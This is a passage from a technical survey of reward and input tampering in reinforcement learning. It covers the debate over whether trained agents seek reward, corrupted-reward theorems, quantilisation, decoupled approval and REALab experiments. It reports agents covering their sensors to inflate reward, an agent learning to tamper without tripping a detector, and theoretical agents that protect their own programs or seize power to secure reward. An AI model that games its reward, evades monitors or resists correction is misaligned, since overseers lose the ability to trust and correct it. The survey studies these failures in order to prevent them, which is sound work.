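Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) calls this kind of process rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine the solution it learns. One learner can therefore learn to do the task while another with the same reward and sensor learns to cover the sensor.

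The remaining condition is that the agent keeps learning. *Two Notions of a Goal: Target States vs. Success Metrics* (2025) distinguishes agents with a training cut-off, which no longer learn after deployment, from continual learners, which learn and act at the same time. Suppose a cleaning robot trains in a simulator without cloths and its designers then freeze its parameters. It may still drop a cloth on its lens by accident, but the accident can't reinforce anything. Freezing the parameters would not, however, remove any tampering habit the robot had learned in training.

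### Does a trained agent seek reward?

Exploration is central to a broader dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that most people misunderstand what reward does. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Under this definition, the agent need not represent reward internally. Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, and later specified that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

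Turner's argument starts from the fact that the agent acts first, and the reward that follows strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Suppose that a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a trash can. The robot's computations at that time are probably about the trash, such as recognising it and moving an arm towards it, so the reward strengthens these computations. If the robot then comes to represent the fact that the button causes its training updates, it could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press the button again. But its training has never reinforced acting for the sake of an update, so on Turner's account it has no motive to press it.

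Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it also selects for everything that regularly accompanies reward. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Training can't favour one over the other until the agent experiences one without the other. Tampering would give it reward without a red object, but the agent may never tamper.

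Convergence theorems provide one reply. Under standard conditions, the values in Q-learning approach those of the best policy for the observed reward. The main conditions are that the agent can tell apart all situations that matter, tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and reduces its learning rate at a suitable speed. If the best policy includes tampering, the agent will eventually learn to tamper. Turner accepts the mathematics but denies that it applies to real agents. A person isn't forced to travel across the world for a drug just because it would be extremely rewarding, and an AI in the real world that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

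This answer is convincing for a robot in a street, where many actions are irreversible and the number of possible situations is enormous. It is much weaker for a small simulated world that resets after every episode, because a computer can run through 64,000 attempts quickly and nothing the learner does can damage it. Even if an experiment in such a world reliably produces wireheading, it doesn't show that a robot in a street would ever discover it.

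Accidental discovery is a more direct problem for the argument, and Turner addresses it. He agrees that if an AI happens to hit the reward button early in training, the update will make it more likely to hit the button again. He therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can model the effects of pressing it. A sufficiently reflective AI, he argues, would then leave the button alone, because pressing it would change what the AI cares about and so prevent it from achieving its present goals. A learner that consists of a table will never model the effects of anything, so the button would have to stay out of its reach permanently.

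In the discussion that followed, Turner gave an example of how an agent might avoid such an update. A reflective agent has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. It could predict that getting the blueberry would lead it to favour blueberries, and stay out of the maze to prevent this. Another participant objected that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. Turner's answer assumes that the agent acts on the goals it already has, and that being able to predict reward doesn't make reward its goal. Both arguments rely on a predictive ability that simple model-free learners lack.

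Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned how much incomplete exploration can explain. He wrote that it could lead an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two agreed perfectly in practice. If they often differ slightly, training will tend to favour a policy that selects the actions it expects to be rewarded, because it will tend to outperform one that tries to do the task. For example, if the only flaw in a cleaning robot's reward is that a cloth over the lens scores well, the robot may never encounter the flaw. But if glare hides a dirty tile whenever the robot stops at a certain angle, it will earn slightly more reward there in the course of its ordinary movements, and the updates will reinforce stopping at that angle. Training can therefore favour reward over the task before the robot has ever covered its lens, though this does not show that the robot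 would go on to look for a cloth.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like learning algorithms, defended a narrower version of Turner's claim. He would change "won't try to maximise reward" to "won't necessarily try to maximise reward", and apply the claim to a class of model-based learners that includes humans. If reward and task completion coincide in the first few examples, he argued, an agent may come to want the task, the reward or both, and it is hard to predict which. An agent that mostly wants the task, and is intelligent enough to understand its situation, may then deliberately avoid situations in which the two no longer coincide, as a person may avoid an addictive drug. Byrnes did not offer this as a safety measure, because an agent could protect bad goals the same way.

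Byrnes's version is easier to defend, but the deliberate avoidance it describes requires foresight. A Q-learner that has never covered its sensor isn't avoiding that action. It will cover the sensor as soon as exploration or a high starting value leads it to, and it will do so again if that increases its reward.

### Tables and large networks

Much of Turner's description of learning is exactly right for a learner that uses a table. Each update changes a single entry, so practising one form of tampering teaches the learner nothing about any other. If it has learned to cover its lens with a cloth, and the designers remove the cloth but leave a switch that sets its reward counter, it has to discover the switch from scratch. By Turner's definition, it behaved as a reward optimiser when it chose between work and the cloth, but it has no general tendency to seek reward. This doesn't justify a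 low estimate of the risk, because the convergence guarantee can apply in a small environment with repeated attempts, and a learner can end up tampering without having reward as a goal.

In a large network, a policy gradient update changes parameters that many situations share, so reinforcing one action can also change the probability of actions the agent has never tried. Reinforcing cleaning could strengthen habits that keep the camera clear, and reinforcing one kind of tampering could make other kinds more likely. There are too many possible situations for the agent to try everything, so a guarantee of finding the best policy is irrelevant in practice. A network can also learn to predict the consequences of actions, even when the algorithm that trains it is model-free. This ability makes possible both the deliberate avoidance that Byrnes describes and the pursuit of reward that Christiano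 expects.

Turner allowed that training on very different tasks might lead a network to seek reward. Each task, such as solving mazes or writing sonnets, reinforces its own skills, but all of them could reinforce thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. It classifies each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking, meaning that the agent reasons about how to obtain reward, or reliant on task-specific skills. The more successful kind becomes more common, and each kind improves with practice.

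With a single task, reward-seeking takes over from the task-specific skill if it starts out more effective and the skill doesn't improve too fast, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to overtake the skill. With many tasks, practice on one can also increase reward-seeking on the others. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if training included enough different tasks. The simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do. The post treats these as hypotheses to test and warns against taking the details too seriously. It also notes that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training situation.

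A comment on *Physics of RL* argues that an agent can learn to tamper with its reward without planning to. A policy might wirehead slightly by chance, which leads to a policy that does so more often, until it reliably sets its reward very high. This is the same process as in the two-situation example, extended by generalisation. The resulting network could have a broad habit of interfering with its reward without ever reasoning about reward, so we would miss it if we counted only explicit reasoning.

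Turner has since withdrawn one of his supporting arguments. He had argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent pursued it early in training, before it knew what reward was. In 2025, he accepted that this does not hold for language models, which learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees with its basic point that agents do not pursue reward by definition, but considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

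Observing a large model's behaviour may not reveal whether it pursues reward for its own sake or because reward serves some other goal, since both motives can produce the same actions. Researchers would normally try to distinguish them by testing how honestly the model answers questions about its aims. But *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) reports a model that responded to almost any such question by speculating at length about the test's real purpose, and its reasoning would fit nearly any interpretation.

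## Can the learner tell from its own data that its input is false?

A learner can infer almost nothing about how its rewards were produced from the rewards alone, so it cannot rely on them to recognise and ignore false ones. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for every possible learner, including ones far more sophisticated than Q-learning. They then looked for assumptions and extra data that would change this result.

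### Two worlds that give the same data

Their model, the corrupt-reward decision process, has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Each state $s$ has a true reward $R^*(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(R^*(s)\big)$$

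Where the sensor works, the corruption function $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The corruption function for the shower therefore maps every true reward to 1. The learner always knows which state it is in and what reward it observed, but it never sees the true reward function $R^*$ or $C_s$.

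The paper measures failure by regret, which is the total true reward the best policy for the actual world would collect in $t$ steps minus the total the learner collects. A learner's worst-case regret over a set of possible worlds is its highest regret in any of them.

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns a set of worlds $\mathcal M$ that contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with possible rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1. For every policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and number of steps $t$,

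$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi', s_0, t).$$

In other words, no learner can have less than half the worst-case regret of the worst possible learner.

Suppose that the robot chooses at every step between the kitchen, where it always observes a reward of 0, and the shower, where it always observes 1. Its sensor may be accurate, or it may swap 0 and 1, so that the kitchen is really worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot would observe the same data in either case, however long it collected them. If it spends $n$ of 100 steps in the shower, its regret is $100-n$ if the sensor is accurate and $n$ if it is not, so one of the two is at least 50. A Q-learner would settle in the shower and risk a regret of nearly 100. A robot that tossed a coin at every step would have an expected regret of 50 in either case, and no learning algorithm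 can guarantee less.

The general proof uses the same trick. For any world, construct a mirror world by replacing $R^*(s)$ with $1-R^*(s)$ and $C_s(x)$ with $C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel out, so the observed rewards stay the same and every policy behaves alike in both worlds. A policy with an expected true total of $G$ in the original world has a total of $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get in the original. The regret there is $G_{\max}-G$. The best possible total in the mirror world is $t-G_{\min}$, so the regret there is

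$$(t-G_{\min})-(t-G) = G-G_{\min}.$$

The two regrets add up to $G_{\max}-G_{\min}$, so at least one is half that or more. Applying this to the world with the widest gap between its best and worst policies proves the theorem.

The theorem covers every rule for choosing actions from past data, so it still applies to a learner with a world model or unlimited computation. It depends on mirror worlds, in which a sensor reports good as bad and bad as good, and few designers would worry about those. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if the reward can be corrupted in any way, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. They therefore went on to restrict the kinds of corruption allowed.

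### When only a few states are corrupt

Their main assumption is that the designers have made some states safe and that at most $q$ of the others, the risky ones, are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the learner can get from any state to any other, it can stay in any state, and high rewards are common. Specifically, for any threshold between 0 and 1, the fraction of risky states with a reward below the threshold is at most the threshold itself, so at most half of them have a reward below 0.5.

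Even this doesn't protect a learner that maximises observed reward. Suppose ten rooms have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two rooms are corrupt. The learner settles in the room with an observed reward of 1. But the same data fit a world in which that room is really worth 0.1 and the room with an observed reward of 0.1 is really worth 1. In that world, the learner gets 0.9 less than it could at every step. With $n$ risky states, the loss per step can reach $1-1/n$.

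A more careful agent could treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, and try to maximise the true reward. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent can do just as badly. After exploring, it will normally prefer one room, and a similar swap produces a world in which that room is the worst. This is a worst case, and an agent with good reason to think such swaps improbable would usually do well. But that reason would have to come from its designers, since visiting the rooms again yields the same ten numbers.

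### Choosing at random among good-enough states

The swap works because the learner's choice is predictable. Everitt and colleagues therefore tried a quantilising agent, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. It explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold $\tau$ and stays there. With a threshold of 0.55, it would choose among the five rooms with observed rewards from 0.6 to 1. In the swapped world, the true rewards of those rooms are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so it gets 0.62 per step on average, compared with 0.1 for the maximiser. When the sensor is accurate, it averages 0.8 per step, which is 0.2 less than the maximiser gets.

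Under the assumptions above, at least $(1-\tau)N$ of $N$ states reach the threshold. At most $q$ of these are corrupt, and at worst a corrupt state is worth nothing. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

$$\tau\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\tau)N}\right), \qquad \text{which is highest at } \tau = 1-\sqrt{q/N}, \text{ where it equals } \left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2.$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

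Randomising helps because a maximiser seeks out the states where corruption has inflated the reward. It would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random. Ordinary exploration is no substitute, because it randomises over actions rather than states. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1, while many other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Random actions mostly lead to the corrupt state, but a quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states and picks each half the time.

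The guarantee is only useful if corrupt states are rare, which is doubtful for input tampering. Suppose the cleaning robot's state includes whether a cloth covers its lens. Every arrangement of dirt then has two states, one with the lens clear and one with it covered, so half of all states are corrupt and the guaranteed reward drops from 0.94 to 0.09. All the covered states appear perfectly clean, while few of the others do, so a random choice among the best-looking states would probably pick a covered one. Everitt and colleagues suggest that wireheading may be rare among an agent's possible policies, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. But their guarantee depends on how many states are corrupt, and a single unusual action can lead to many of them.

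They also ran an experiment in a small grid. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and empty tiles worth 0.1. The agents could move in four directions or stay put, and nothing reset when they reached a goal. Q-learning took a random action 10% of the time. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses higher-valued actions more often, explored more. The table gives the average reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

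| Agent | One goal: observed / true | Two goals: observed / true | Four goals: observed / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
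| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, where it observed 0.1 more reward per step than on a goal tile but lost nearly all the true reward. Adding goal tiles did not change this. The quantilising agents did much better with two or four goals, but individual runs varied widely because each agent ended up either on a goal or on the corrupt tile.

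The results with one goal are lower than they should be. Since every empty tile is worth 0.1, all three thresholds select the same tiles: the goals and the corrupt tile. A random choice among these should give a true reward of about 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four, whatever the threshold. The figures for two and four goals are close to this, but those for one goal range from 0.38 down to 0.05, which is too far off to be chance in 100 runs. Presumably the agent in the experiment didn't choose exactly as the definition requires. The theoretical guarantee also doesn't apply to this grid, because most of its tiles have low rewards.

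### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an advanced agent that looks for an explanation of its rewards. When designers give it a large reward, they mean to tell it that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may instead conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them, and according to the paper, "no observation can refute that".

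Cohen and Hutter illustrate this in an article for The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. After a while, two rules fit all the rewards so far: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the rule about the box. No test can refute the rule about the camera, because the reward is always the number the camera reads.

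In the kitchen and the shower, more data left the robot exactly as ignorant as before. Here, more data count against the explanation that the designers intended. The argument rests on six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for how its environment works, including where its rewards come from.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
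3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended explanation.
4. Testing the explanations against each other costs little reward.
5. An agent with a wide enough choice of actions could probably gain the power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest over this.

The first four assumptions concern whether the agent would make the test and then pursue what the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues need the last two for their much broader conclusion that such an agent would compete with people for all available energy in order to protect its camera.

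Designers could try to make the third or fourth assumption false. A built-in bias towards the intended explanation would help, but they would have to specify what in the world the reward refers to, which using a reward was supposed to make unnecessary. They could also punish the agent for blocking the camera, so that running the test would lower its reward, but this would work only as long as they could detect every way of blocking it.

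Another objection is that the paper test refutes the rule about the box only if the agent treats every reward as correct. The agent could instead decide that the number on the box is still what matters and that this reward was a mistake. But it would then need a way to tell which rewards are mistaken, and the agent in the ten rooms had none.

Turner's objection that being able to predict reward doesn't make reward an agent's goal applies here too. Cohen discusses it in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Even so, an agent that keeps revising its idea of success to fit the rewards it has observed, and then pursues success in that sense, will behave as Cohen and colleagues predict, whatever its deeper motive. This doesn't show that training produces such agents.

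A Q-learner doesn't meet the first assumption, since it doesn't think of explanations or plan tests. It can still learn to block the camera by trial and error, because its algorithm already treats whatever the camera records as reward.

### Feedback from somewhere else

An ordinary learner finds out a state's reward only by visiting that state, so if the reward it observes there is inflated, nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback, in which a learner in one state also receives reports about the rewards of other states. For instance, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person how good it is to stand in the shower.

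Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either state might be corrupt, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the learner receives reports on the rewards of both states in each state it visits. If the reports from both states give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, the learner knows these are the true rewards, because any other rewards would require both states to be corrupt.

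When reports conflict, the learner needs more of them. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can find the true reward of every state in finite expected time if, for each state, it can get reports from at least one safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, the majority is right because at most $q$ reports can be wrong. If the learner then acts on what it has learned, its average regret per step approaches zero. A model-free learner could also benefit if its designers trained it on the rewards established by majority vote instead of the reward it observes in each state.

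The proof shows only that this is possible. It assumes a learner that acts at random, and it bounds the time needed at $4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$ steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart, by the quickest route. For 25 states, 5 actions and $D = 8$, the bound is about $8\times10^{16}$ steps.

Ordinary rewards fail the condition as soon as any state is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues think occasional careful evaluations by people, given while the agent is back in a safe laboratory, could meet it, and so could stories that describe many different situations. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly give information about states within easy reach.

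The theorem also assumes that the learner always knows which state it is in. A learner that optimises raw input doesn't, because a photograph in front of the lens falsifies the apparent state along with the reward. A cloth on the lens also goes wherever the robot goes, so moving to another room doesn't provide an independent observation. The paper leaves open the problems of false signals about the current state and of corruption that the agent's own actions can change, as in a delusion box. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, studies a milder problem in which the learner sometimes doesn't observe its reward at all, which at least doesn't push the updates in the wrong direction.

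### Rating one action while taking another

A team at DeepMind turned decoupling into a practical change to model-free algorithms. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, replace reward with approval, which is a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The learner can therefore set its discount factor to 0 and simply prefer the action with the highest rating. At each step it draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks for a rating of the other, $k$. Only the policy for $k$ changes:

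$$\Delta w = \alpha\,\big[h(x,k) + c\big]\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid x)$$

Here $h(x,k)$ is the true rating, and $c$ is the change that action $a$ makes to the rating before it reaches the learner. Because the learner draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average effect of the corruption is the average of $c$ times the average of $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid x)$. The second average is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The corruption therefore makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction.

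For example, suppose the true rating is 1 for working and 0 for covering the sensor, and covering adds 10 to the next rating. If the learner asked about the action it had just taken, covering would get 10 and working would get 1. If it instead draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, and covers the sensor with probability $p$, the average rating is $1+10p$ for working and $10p$ for covering. Working's average is 1 higher, however often the learner covers its sensor.

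In 95 of 100 runs of a test case with these numbers, the decoupled policy gradient favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time. The same algorithm without decoupling never did. In a test on 1000 randomly generated worlds with 10 states and 4 actions each, the decoupled version reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own true return in every world, while the version without decoupling did so in 35% of them.

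Decoupled Q-learning needs a correction because the action taken and the action asked about are drawn independently only for a given policy, and the policy changes during training. While covering the sensor has the higher value, the learner usually covers it and usually asks about covering, so most questions about covering get inflated ratings. While working has the higher value, the learner mostly asks about working and gets accurate, and therefore lower, ratings. Covering can therefore keep a higher value even though no question affects its own rating. Uesato and colleagues fix this by using a larger learning rate for actions the learner rarely asks about. In the same test case, decoupled Q-learning favoured the honest action in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it.

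### A reward that the agent can pick up

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world for testing such methods. Instead of a protected channel for reward, the world has two blocks that store the reward as the distance between them along one axis. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object. The program puts one block back in its place whenever it writes a new reward, so moving that block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every later reading.

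In the main task, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The approval ratings came from a neural network that they had already trained on the same task with secure access to the true reward. The ratings included no explicit penalty for tampering.

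| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

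The standard agent carried off the blocks and ignored the apples. The agents that learned from approval without decoupling mostly gathered apples, but picked up a block when their route took them next to one. Their discount factor was 0, so they had no reason to cross the room for a later rating. Much of the improvement therefore comes from approval itself, and decoupling reduces tampering further. An agent with a secure reward still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from carelessness, so 6% is a better baseline than zero.

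Each figure is an average of two training runs, or three for the standard agents. Tampering rates varied by 20% between the standard agents' runs but by less than 3% for the other agents, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real. The rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7 may not be real, because returns varied by up to 1. A second task adds little evidence for decoupling, because the supervising network there did penalise tampering and the approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes even without decoupling.

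Penalising an agent for detected tampering can teach it to evade the detector. The tampering detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples, caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that was not in its training data. Uesato and colleagues then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector indicated tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. The agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

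### What decoupled approval requires

The supervisor has to rate actions that the agent doesn't take and foresee their long-term consequences. In the experiments, a network that had already mastered the task supplied these ratings over roughly 100 million steps, so the results concern what the algorithm reinforces, not whether people could do the rating. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but that feedback was about what the learners were actually doing, which is easier to judge.

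The proof also requires tampering to shift all ratings by the same amount. It fails if covering the sensor raises only the rating for that action, for instance because the agent persuades its supervisor that covering the sensor is a good idea. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and consider the proof's assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method would still work if the agent rarely chose such actions, but haven't proved it. A similar separation is possible for language models that grade their own work.

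Tampering often replaces a rating instead of shifting it. If covering the sensor sets the next rating to 2 regardless of the question, the average update is $1-p$ times what it would be without corruption, where $p$ is again the probability of covering. The learner still moves towards honest work, but more slowly the more it tampers. If the sensor stays covered permanently and every later rating is 2, the average update is zero, so the learner has no incentive to tamper but also can't learn the task.

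## Would a world model prevent it?

Decoupled feedback changes where a learner's ratings come from, whereas other proposals give the learner a world model. Foresight alone makes tampering easier to find, because the cleaning robot could work out that a cloth over its lens will bring a reward of 0 without ever having dropped one there. The robot has a reason to leave the lens alone only if it uses the model to judge its plans by the predicted state of the floor, in which case the cloth would look useless.

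A model-free learner can discover the effect of dropping the cloth only by chance. Once a higher reward has followed, nothing in its value table counts against dropping the cloth again.

### Planners that predict reward

In the two-situation example, the Q-learner had to try covering its sensor three times before it rated covering highest. A planner with a correct model of both situations can evaluate covering without trying it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a two-step lookahead, the return is 1.9 for working and 1.8 for covering, so the planner works. With a three-step lookahead, the return is 2.71 for working and 3.42 for covering, so it covers the sensor on its first move. The planner has the same objective as the Q-learner but doesn't depend on chance to discover tampering.

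*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) makes this point about the best planners that theory can describe. Its agents are modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives each one a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but studying it shows which problems would remain even with perfect planning.

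Every action in their set-up has two parts. One part acts on an inner environment, which returns an observation $o^e_t$. The other is a program $d_t$ of the agent's choosing, which the delusion box applies to that observation before the agent receives it:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The box's program at first leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program and so observe whatever it likes. Ring and Orseau asked what four agents would do with the box. All four plan in the same way and differ mainly in what they count as success.

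| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of its observation | Sets its reward to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged from its observations | Produces the shortest observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
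| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

Let $p$ be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the existence of a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than $p$. Not using it is worth less than $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would earn full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds when $\bar r$ is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower probability. It halves the value of a goal for every step of delay, so if reaching the goal without the box takes 10 steps and a convincing sequence of observations takes 3, it uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

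The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because only the inner environment, not the box's output, can help it find out which of the worlds containing a box it is in. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It would be a poor cleaner, though, because it would value cleaning only for the information it provides.

They offer arguments, not proofs, and assume that the agent has already explored enough to consider a delusion box as probable as the argument requires. They therefore argue that excellent planning doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, but not that a planner would tamper before it has any evidence that tampering is possible.

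The reinforcement-learning agent can forge its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their whole view of the world. The cleaning robot can't forge its reward this selectively by covering its lens, because its reward program and its controller use the same picture. Everitt and colleagues note that sharing an observation in this way weakens the agent's incentive to falsify it, since the agent may need the information for later actions, and that using separate observations removes this restraint.

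An agent that can still see can use its sight to protect its reward. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case they consider, the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the box to output 0. The best reinforcement-learning agent then receives a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its own program survives, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival. A Q-learner could also learn to obstruct the person who uncovers its sensor, but only after it had tried, by chance, an action that delayed them.

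### A planner that heads straight for the sensor

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements approximations of AIXI and related agents in small simulated worlds. In the wireheading demonstration, the agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its own sensors, after which every reward reads as the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans by simulating futures up to six steps ahead. It explores normally until the sensor tile comes within those six steps, then gives up its search and goes directly to that tile. From then on, every action brings the maximum reward and the agent does nothing useful.

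The agent tampered without prior trial, since it had never visited the tile before, but its world model must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration shows that a planner will carry out such a plan, but not that it could work out from experience that its sensors are vulnerable.

The same thesis tested how well a model-free learner finds a reward by chance. The Q-learning agent took a random action 5% of the time and started with high values to encourage exploration. In a 10 × 10 maze, it rarely found even the honest dispenser within 200 steps, partly because different places in the maze looked alike to it. A learner this slow to find the reward its designers intended would presumably be slow to find a sensor tile too. Such demonstrations are scarce. In 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* still described the empirical evidence as limited, and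 it listed work by Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) in the theoretical literature on wireheading.

A planner can try tampering without being sure that it works. The agent with the magic box had two explanations for its reward, the number on the box and the number the camera reads. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent in a similar position. An ordinary Bayesian planner weights each explanation by its probability, and it gains from trying tampering because it can change course once it knows which explanation is right.

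Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 per step under both explanations, while tampering earns 2 if the camera explanation is right and 0 if the box explanation is right. The planner has 100 steps left and gives the camera explanation a 10% probability. If it tampers for one step and then sticks with whichever action proved better, its expected total is about 109, compared with 100 if it never tampers.

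A pessimistic planner judges each plan by the worst forecast among the explanations it considers probable enough. It expects a reward of 0 per step from tampering and 1 from work, so it never runs the test. This protection fails if the box explanation isn't probable enough to count, or if an accident blocks the camera and reveals which explanation is right.

### Judging plans by the state of the world

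Everitt and colleagues analyse designs of this kind with diagrams in which arrows stand for causes. In the cleaning robot's case, one path runs from an action to the dirt, then to the picture, then to the reward. Another runs from an action to the condition of the camera, then to the picture and the reward. An agent can have an incentive to tamper only if some path runs from its action, through the thing it would tamper with, to the quantity it maximises, so removing every such path removes the incentive. The presence of a path doesn't prove that the agent will use it.

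Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should maximise a utility function defined on the world as its model represents it. Everitt and Hutter write the objective of a reward-maximising planner and that of Hibbard's agent, for a single action $a$, as

$$V_{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r, \qquad V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

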